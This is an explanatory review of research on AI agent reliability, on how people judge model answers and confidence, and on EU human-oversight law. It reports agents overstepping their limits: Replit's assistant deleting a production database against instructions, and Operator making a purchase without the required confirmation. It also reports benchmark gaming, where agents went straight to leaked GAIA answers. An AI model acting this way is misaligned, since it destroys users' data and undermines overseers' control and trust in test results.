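Some of the improvement in calibration could occur even if agents got no better at judging their own work. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, so an agent that always reports 95% confidence scores 0.65 if it succeeds on 60% of tasks and 0.85 if it succeeds on 80%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and calibration by 0.16, which is about what we would expect if stated confidence had stayed at the same high level. The study's graphs for τ-bench show severe overconfidence in all of the agents, with modest improvement only in the newer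 Claude models. The GAIA results are better evidence of a real change, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, and it could not have been if it had always reported near-certainty.

Discrimination, which an overseer needs to decide which results to check, improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. On the dashboard, AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is tied for the lowest AUROC, which is barely better than chance. A manager with time to check a fifth of that agent's work would do little better by choosing the fifth it was least confident about than by choosing at random.

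These scores come from asking the agent for a number after it has finished. Other methods, such as training a separate predictor on the agent's records or examining the model's internal probabilities, might do better. The researchers chose the simple question because it is the method most customers of commercial models can use.

### Faults and rewordings

On average, agents kept 97% of their normal accuracy when the researchers injected faults such as server crashes, but only 86% when they reworded the instructions, for example in a more informal style. Newer models handled rewordings somewhat better, but the problem remained. It was worse on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and base every later step on the results.

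The fault test selected 20% of tool calls for a fault, but according to the paper's outline of the code, it then gave each of those calls up to three chances to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three attempts fail 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have a 19% chance of seeing an error. The rewordings, by contrast, affected every task. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers only some of the disruptions that agents meet in practice, and the comparison doesn't show that agents can cope with a service that stays down.

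GPT-4o had instructions to preserve every detail when it reworded the tasks, but the only check the paper describes is an automatic clean-up that removed formatting errors and very short texts. If some versions lost a detail, part of the drop in accuracy would reflect a harder or different task. The result may therefore overstate how sensitive agents are to wording alone, though it is still relevant to practice because real users leave out details too.

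### Would enough accuracy make reliability redundant?

An agent that succeeds on every task is also consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time. Measuring reliability separately could therefore seem pointless, since models would become reliable anyway as they improve.

The data give this objection some support. Across the dashboard's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92. But most of that link comes from the predictability score, which, like calibration, tends to rise with accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the average of consistency and robustness is only about 0.55, and for outcome consistency alone it is 0.43. These figures are rough, since there are only 15 agents and several come from the same developers. They suggest that the overall score adds little information beyond accuracy, but that some of its components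 add a good deal. For example, two agents that each get about 50% of tasks right have outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only when accuracy is close to perfect. They say agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at 99% accuracy, one a day at 99.9%, and one every hundred days at 99.999%. Even at the lowest of these rates, the harm would depend on what the mistake was.

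Their doubt is based on models that are no longer the newest. The dashboard includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but not Claude Opus 4.8 or later models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. The 2026 models the group added were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Finding out whether the pattern has continued will require new tests.

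Testing such agents has also become harder. While preparing the final version, the group found that agents could reach GAIA's answers. A file in their working folder contained the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark they were taking, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the answers. The group closed these routes because they could have raised accuracy without making the agents better at the tasks.

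### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted an entire production database (the live data a business runs on) despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Replit's chief executive apologised.

A test that reports only average success would count the deletion as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted answer. Rabanser and colleagues therefore multiply how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are. They rate seriousness as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to the worst violation in each task, then subtract the product from 1 to get the safety score. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the oldest. Wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation across all models.

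Even this score is an average. An agent that commits a minor violation in 20% of tasks scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. An agent that does something disastrous in 5% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95. A reader can tell them apart only by looking at frequency and severity separately.

Rabanser and colleagues believe that their tests could have given early warning of the Replit failure, by revealing severe errors or by checking whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deletion when the instructions were reworded. This is a judgement in hindsight, because nobody ran the tests on that agent beforehand. It is plausible if the agent was prone to such actions, but much less plausible if it took them very rarely. An agent that destroys data once in 1,000 tasks would have an 88% chance of completing all 130 τ-bench runs (five for each of the 26 tasks) without destroying any.

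### Agents that assist and agents that act alone

How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. When a programmer reviews suggested code before using it, an inconsistent agent wastes time but usually does no lasting damage. Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide use of coding assistants that are far from reliable. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no such check, so its failures reach customers directly. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to unsupervised work, much as an aircraft needs certification before it carries passengers.

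Some assistants don't need to be consistent. A tool for brainstorming or writing stories would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. The researchers therefore advise users to ignore scores that aren't relevant to their purpose.

Accepting less reliability from assistants makes sense only if people catch the errors and the agent waits for approval. Zhou and colleagues found that laypeople often accepted wrong answers they couldn't easily check. Early in 2025, a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent only to find cheap eggs for delivery. The agent bought them, for $31.43 in all, without the user confirmation that OpenAI's safeguards required.

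Both Operator and the Replit assistant were technically able to take actions that their instructions prohibited. Pan and colleagues recommend writing an agent's instructions as carefully as those for a junior employee, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Permissions and separate checks that the agent can't override should set the limits. A coding agent without permission to delete the production database can't delete it on any run, however inconsistent the agent is.

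## How people guess what a model can do: the human generalization experiment

Even when permissions limit what a model can do, someone still has to decide which tasks to give it. Nobody can test a model on every question first, so people see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They also showed that a model can answer more questions correctly than another and still do worse in use, because people trust it with questions it can't answer.

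### Fixed questions and chosen questions

A benchmark gives every model the same questions. If p(x) is the share of the test that question x makes up, and t(x, f) is 1 when model f gets it right and 0 when it doesn't, then

benchmark score = Σ p(x) × t(x, f)

In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x | f), the share of model f's work that question x makes up:

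performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f)

This figure can rise because the model answers more questions correctly or because people choose better questions for it.

The human generalization function describes how a person's belief about a model's performance on one question changes after they see its answer to another. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary maths, but learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The person's belief that model f will get question x right, after seeing its answer to question x′, is written b(x | x′, f). They might then use the model for every question where this belief is above, say, 90%.

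### How a better model can do worse

One model dominates another if it gets right every question that the other gets right. On a fixed test, it can never score lower. Vafa and colleagues describe two models that differ only in calculus. With 100 questions of each kind, the results would be:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 right | 100 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 right | 0 right |
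| Multivariable calculus | 0 right | 100 right |
| Score on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user trusts it with | 100 (arithmetic) | 300 (everything) |
| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

The user works out that Model 1 can do only arithmetic and uses it for nothing else. Model 2 can do multivariable calculus, which students normally learn after single-variable calculus, so the user assumes it can do single-variable calculus too.

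Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one dominates the other, as long as the better one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In their proof, users give the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it answers correctly, so the better model scores 0% and the weaker one 100%. Real users are unlikely to choose this badly, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

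A model that scores lower in use also isn't always less useful. Model 1 gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while Model 2 gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. Model 2 is more useful if a wrong answer does less harm than that, and less useful if it does more.

### Nearly 19,000 guesses

In the survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks: MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks designed to be difficult for language models.

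When the researchers paired questions at random, the answer to one question usually didn't change people's expectations about the other. A right answer about a TV sitcom, for example, had no effect on expectations about arithmetic. The researchers therefore ran the survey in stages and used BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs where a change was more likely, so such pairs are much more common in the data than they would be by chance.

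People's reactions were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT predicted whether beliefs would change with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. GPT-4 reached 0.64, but it was given only ten examples, whereas BERT was trained on the survey.

Wrong answers affected people's beliefs more than right ones. BERT predicted an average 46% chance that a belief would change after a wrong answer, and 32% after a right one. People also seemed to take failure on an easy question as a bad sign for harder ones, but success on an easy question as little evidence either way. Language models don't always fit this pattern, though it would be a sensible one to expect from a person. In one case, Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions football players held after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would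 solve a nearly identical problem, but it got that one wrong.

### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models on 500 random pairs of questions. For each pair, they used BERT to estimate a person's belief b that the model would answer the second question correctly. The pair earned b points if the model did and α(1 − b) points if it didn't. The weight α sets how much more a mistake matters than a right answer. At a belief of 80%, for instance, a right answer earns 0.8 points and a wrong one 0.2α. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

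The weight also determines how sure a user should be before relying on the model. If a wrong answer costs α times what a right one is worth, using the model pays off only when b is above α/(1 + α). Kalai and colleagues' penalties follow the same rule, except that here the user, not the model, decides whether to take the risk. Here are the scores for five of the models:

| How sure the user must be | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
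|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (α = 1) | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% (α = 9) | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% (α = 19) | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% (α = 99) | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. But the gap between the two models at 99% is only 0.013, compared with 0.103 at 50%, and it depends on simulated beliefs.

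The score at 99% also measures something narrower than harm to users. With α at 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average doubt people had about those questions. On average, the simulated users gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions they got wrong. The score hardly reflects how many such questions there were, so it barely rewards GPT-4 for making fewer mistakes. A user who insisted on being 99% sure wouldn't rely on either model when only 60% sure. The result is reasonable evidence that people don't know where GPT-4 will fail, but weak evidence that they would be safer with Alpaca.

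The survey also differed from ordinary use. Participants answered questions about unnamed, hypothetical models and saw one answer at a time, while a regular chatbot user has seen hundreds. They received $2.50 for 15 judgments, and none of their own work depended on the answers. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so their ranking may not hold for current ones.

### Judging a model like a person

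In a small follow-up on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that people were better at predicting other people's answers than a model's. When participants were more confident in a person, that person was more often right, but the link was less clear for language models. The human answers came from only 15 people.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested more directly whether people judge an AI as they would a person. They gave ChatGPT 414 school maths problems in August 2023. It got 82% right and did no worse on the problems people found hard, though participants expected it to do worse on those. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, participants' predictions for ChatGPT were about 3 points lower, roughly half the drop they predicted for a human.

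In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between a human and an AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Colours marked the two types of problem. Humans got 78% of the easy ones right and the AI 66%, while on the hard ones humans got 23% and the AI again 66%. Participants then made a final choice for ten problems of each type:

| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
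|---|---|
| Human for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Human for everything | 10.1 |

When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants made the best choice, which was to use it only for the hard problems, and 34% used it for everything. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 73% made the best choice and 15% used it for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people who judge an AI like a person will never settle on the best choice, because they expect an AI that beats humans at hard problems to beat them at easy ones too. More than half did settle on it, so feedback can overcome this assumption. But ordinary tasks don't come with coloured labels, so the pattern would be harder to spot.

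The same habit can make people abandon a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that usually gave good ones. Some reflected misunderstandings a person might have, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the parent had asked which brand to buy. Others were stranger, such as recommending baby food. After the understandable mistakes, 49% of participants asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% after the strange ones.

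### What people learn from experience

In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan suggested that people might get better at predicting language models by using them more. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between the tasks. Participants who ended one task with an estimate of its accuracy 10 points higher than other participants' started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence justified.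 If the results supported a rise from 60% to 70%, a typical participant would have raised their estimate to only about 65%.

The carry-over between tasks seems to conflict with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers don't affect beliefs about unrelated questions. One likely reason is that these participants used the same system for a series of tasks, while the survey showed a single answer. Biswas and colleagues would expect a rational user to start fresh with each task, but some carry-over is sensible if a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

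People also need to find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of wrong answers did not reduce trust.

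Even feedback had a limited effect. In the first experiment, participants felt unsure about the last question, and an assistant they had just seen argue for four wrong answers in a row still persuaded 61% of them. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible, and most products don't include such an instruction. But users of a real model that is right nine times in ten have far fewer chances to notice its faults, and people who ask because they don't know the answer often get no feedback at all.

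Data from real users are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, after adjusting for task, model and country. The study used Claude to judge which conversations succeeded. Early users may also have been more skilled to begin with, and those who got poor results may have stopped using Claude. Experienced users may write better requests without being better at recognizing wrong answers. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) found that extra time and demonstrations improved data-science students' prompts, but the students still had trouble evaluating the answers.

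Background knowledge makes it easier to learn what errors a model makes. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), fluent and intermediate speakers got steadily better at recognising the kinds of error a translation system made, while people with only basic language skills, who most need translation, struggled.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect users to learn slowly where a model is reliable. A model can be compared to a bridge whose pylons are the things it knows and whose long spans are unreliable. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). Users similarly run into a model's weak areas more often than a simple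 count of those areas would suggest. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the walk on the longer ones. Users who could see the pylons would cross only the short spans, but finding the pylons takes a long time when tasks differ in many ways. The theory assumes that a model's knowledge is scattered at random, so developers who concentrate on common requests could do better than it predicts.

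### Teaching users where a model fails

If users learn slowly from experience, someone could tell them directly what a model gets wrong. An earlier study tried this with GPT-3.5 and found that people working with the model were no more accurate afterwards. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because people may know not to trust the model but be unable to answer the question themselves. They repeated the lesson with 20 participants and asked them when they would use the model. Afterwards, 18 were better at anticipating its failures.

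The benefit varied widely by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning, apparently because participants applied warnings where they didn't fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

Better models may also have fewer failure patterns that users can be taught to avoid. Stringham and colleagues sorted school maths problems by the skill they required and looked for skills where a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11%, so a user who learned to avoid it would still face the other 89%. Sorting the problems differently might reveal more patterns, but automatic methods for finding them gave mixed results.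 Developers would also have to recheck the lessons whenever they changed the model.

Changes to the interface may help, but they can backfire. In the speech-translation study, showing users a transcript of the speech helped them understand the system's errors, while highlighting suspected errors encouraged over-reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux's black-box presentation is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to find the errors first.

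### Training models to match expectations

Developers could instead change the model so that its abilities fit what people infer. Rambachan told MIT that developers should take the human generalization function into account when training models on human feedback. For example, a predictor like BERT could identify questions that users will expect a model to get right, and developers could then test and train the model on those questions. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) suggests the more ambitious approach of reproducing the mental processes behind human answers, so that models fail in more familiar ways. No experiments show that these proposals improve people's predictions.

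Matching users' expectations is also not enough. A developer could make Model 2 predictable by removing its ability to do multivariable calculus, but users would lose 100 right answers. Human-like failures also have a drawback, since Studdiford and Lupyan found that people tend to repeat and defend the mistakes they share with models.

Teaching Model 2 single-variable calculus would be the best solution. If that proved too difficult, the developer could train it to decline those questions. A user who relied on it for all 300 questions would then get 200 right answers, 100 refusals and no wrong answers, without having to learn its limits. But the model would have to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

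## How people judge an answer they have read: the calibration gap experiments

People who ask a model a question it can't answer can still avoid the error if they spot it when reading the answer, but participants in the 2024 study of 32 models often failed to do so. Most answers come with an explanation, and a hesitant or muddled one could warn the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers get such warnings. They found that the models' internal probabilities were a fair guide to which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of this to readers. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025.

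### Model confidence and reader confidence

The main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, who each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, while GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions. Participants read a question and the model's answer with its explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers selected questions to cover every level of model confidence, which made the sets harder than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of its questions right, compared with 85% in the larger sample they came from.

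The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They did not show participants any of these numbers. For a multiple-choice question, they took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the four were 0.45, 0.27, 0.09 and 0.09, the model's confidence in A would be 0.45/0.90, or 50%. For a trivia question, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and compared the probabilities of those two words.

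Calibration error measures how far confidence is from the model's accuracy, and the calibration gap is the difference between the readers' error and the model's. To calculate calibration error, the researchers grouped judgements by confidence, took the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged these differences, weighting each group by its number of judgements. For example, if readers are 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 60% are right, and 50% confident in another 40, of which 50% are right, their calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUROC and the readers', where an AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

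| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

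With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they were mostly too confident in the model. With GPT-4o mini, the calibration gap was only 0.024, partly because the model's own confidence was too low on the trivia questions. The discrimination gap, however, was 0.188, the largest of the three. Readers can therefore be almost as well calibrated as a model but much worse at picking out its errors.

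### Longer explanations and expressed doubt

The researchers controlled the confidence and length of the explanations that 179 of the 301 participants read. They told each model to say that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The models could give reasons for whichever level of confidence they were told to express. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about two carts that collide and stick together, but when told to be unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions.

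Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. Each model had already chosen its answer, so the extra words couldn't make it more accurate. They also didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence, a difference that could be chance. Similarly, in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people who evaluated several chatbots over three rounds relied more on surface features such as fluency as the tasks became denser.

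Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models' explanations sound too sure. Training on human feedback favours long, detailed explanations because raters like them, and once a model has stated an answer, it is most likely to continue with text that supports that answer.

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Participants saw the three wordings regardless of how confident the model was. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers later kept only the judgements where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65%, and "sure" matched a confidence above 75%. In these judgements, both gaps were narrower for all three models, as the table shows.

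The true improvement is probably somewhat smaller than these figures, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the readers' AUROC averaged 0.649 and their calibration error 0.203, both still better than with ordinary explanations. No participant used a model whose wording always matched its confidence, so the study can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording or start to ignore it.

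Matched wording also didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Outside an experiment, a reader with doubts could look the answer up.

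### Warnings that readers can act on

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. Some saw no warning, while others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the argument, or coloured highlights on uncertain words. Participants' accuracy was 66% without a warning and 62% to 65% with one, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

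Two of the warnings may even have made people less careful. Highlighted words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, perhaps because the rest of the text then looked safe. Scores for each step led participants to open fewer links and run fewer searches. Villavicencio and colleagues think these participants may have felt able to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. They also point out that a model's uncertainty scores often stay low on wrong answers, which limits how much any display can help.

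The wording used to express uncertainty also affects how people respond to an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) mentions another study in which a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found that "somewhat sure" reduced confidence compared with "sure".

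Sources gave better results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with an AI's help. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as the AI:

| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
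| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased agreement whether the AI was right or wrong, while sources alone increased it only when the AI was right. Contradictions in an explanation could still reveal an error. One wrong answer put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with such contradictions, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) warns that citations can also increase trust when they give an answer little support.

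### Does visible reasoning help people find errors?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning, or an explanation of its answer, helps people spot wrong answers. The 125 participants were high-school graduates, and most of them couldn't solve the science and maths problems they were given. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. Adding DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised both, to 74% and 58%. An explanation that argued for and against the answer raised acceptance of right answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 47%.

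Participants in Palod and colleagues' study judged 60% of answers correctly when shown either the full reasoning or the two-sided explanation, compared with 54% when shown the answer alone. Each figure rests on about 200 judgements, so the six-point gap could be chance. Still, the results are more favourable to reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. Commercial products usually show a summary rather than the full reasoning, and participants shown a summary were right 56% of the time.

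People do much better when the reasoning is short and they know they are looking for a mistake. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted single errors in GPT-5's reasoning, which averaged about four steps. Their 50 participants located 95.5% of the errors in plain step-by-step text and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the sound versions. When the text set out a plan before the solution, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the sound versions, even though this was the most popular format. Real reasoning can be far longer, and people interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found it repetitive and hard to follow, especially when the model went back and corrected itself.

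Missing steps are harder to notice than false ones. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral question and asked whether it contained an error. About two thirds noticed contradictions or invented details, but only 39% noticed that an important step was missing, and 16% reported an error when there was none. Omissions were also the most common flaw in six models' reasoning when no errors had been planted. Compared with a neutral tone, a confident one cut the odds of a reader reporting an error by nearly 40%, though it didn't change how much readers said they trusted the system.

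### Experts and lay readers

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about a subject may be little or no better at judging an AI's answers about it. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600 with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the particular answer appears to matter more. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they already knew the solution, and about 47% of the time otherwise.

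Experienced professionals do better than beginners but still make mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a real system gives wrong advice.

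A trial with a real language model had more encouraging results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical model. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE usually caught these errors, and their assessments had fewer errors overall. But the people best able to check a model may benefit least from using it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced doctors but not by specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

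### When the model is confidently wrong

Matched wording can only pass on information that the model's confidence contains. Take a model that gives 100 answers, 70 of them right, and says "I am sure" about 60 and "I am not sure" about 40. A reader has time to check only the 40 doubtful ones:

| Model's internal confidence | Errors among 40 "not sure" answers | Errors among 60 "sure" answers |
|---|---|---|
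| Useful (AUROC about 0.79) | 24 | 6 |
| Useless (AUROC 0.5) | 12 | 18 |

With the useful signal, about as good as GPT-4o mini's, the reader can catch 24 of the 30 errors, but the other six are more convincing because they are worded confidently. If the signal is useless, the reader catches 12 errors, no more than by checking 40 answers at random, and the remaining 18 are worded confidently too.

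Ordinary users rarely see token probabilities, so many products would have to ask the model to state its confidence, which is often a worse signal. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that, on American medical exam questions, models typically claimed more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong. Their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, GPT-4o's stated confidence differed by only 5.4% between right and wrong answers.

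Newer models vary in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two of them had better Brier scores than a human tester. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, and several did worse than a random guesser that reported its confidence honestly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong. A model's stated confidence can therefore be useful on some kinds of task but not others.

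The way developers ask a model for its confidence can also distort the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was in the user's message. This overconfidence also affected the true-or-false method that Steyvers and colleagues used for trivia questions. Putting the answer in the user's message gave better calibrated scores.

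Better methods would still leave some confident errors. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that frontier models hallucinated in 23.4% of medical reasoning tasks and expressed high confidence even when they did. To catch such errors, a reader needs evidence other than the model's confidence, such as a source. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% if they didn't. But the participants who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 never opened any.

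## The European Union's human oversight rule

Although people often accept an AI's wrong answers, European law relies on human overseers in some of the most sensitive uses of AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Its Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. In July 2026, the EU postponed this requirement until December 2027 at the earliest.

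### Who has to do what

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the purposes, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI components of products covered by those laws, such as surgical robots, can also be high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to Mondaq, adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, because human involvement is a condition for complying with the rules.

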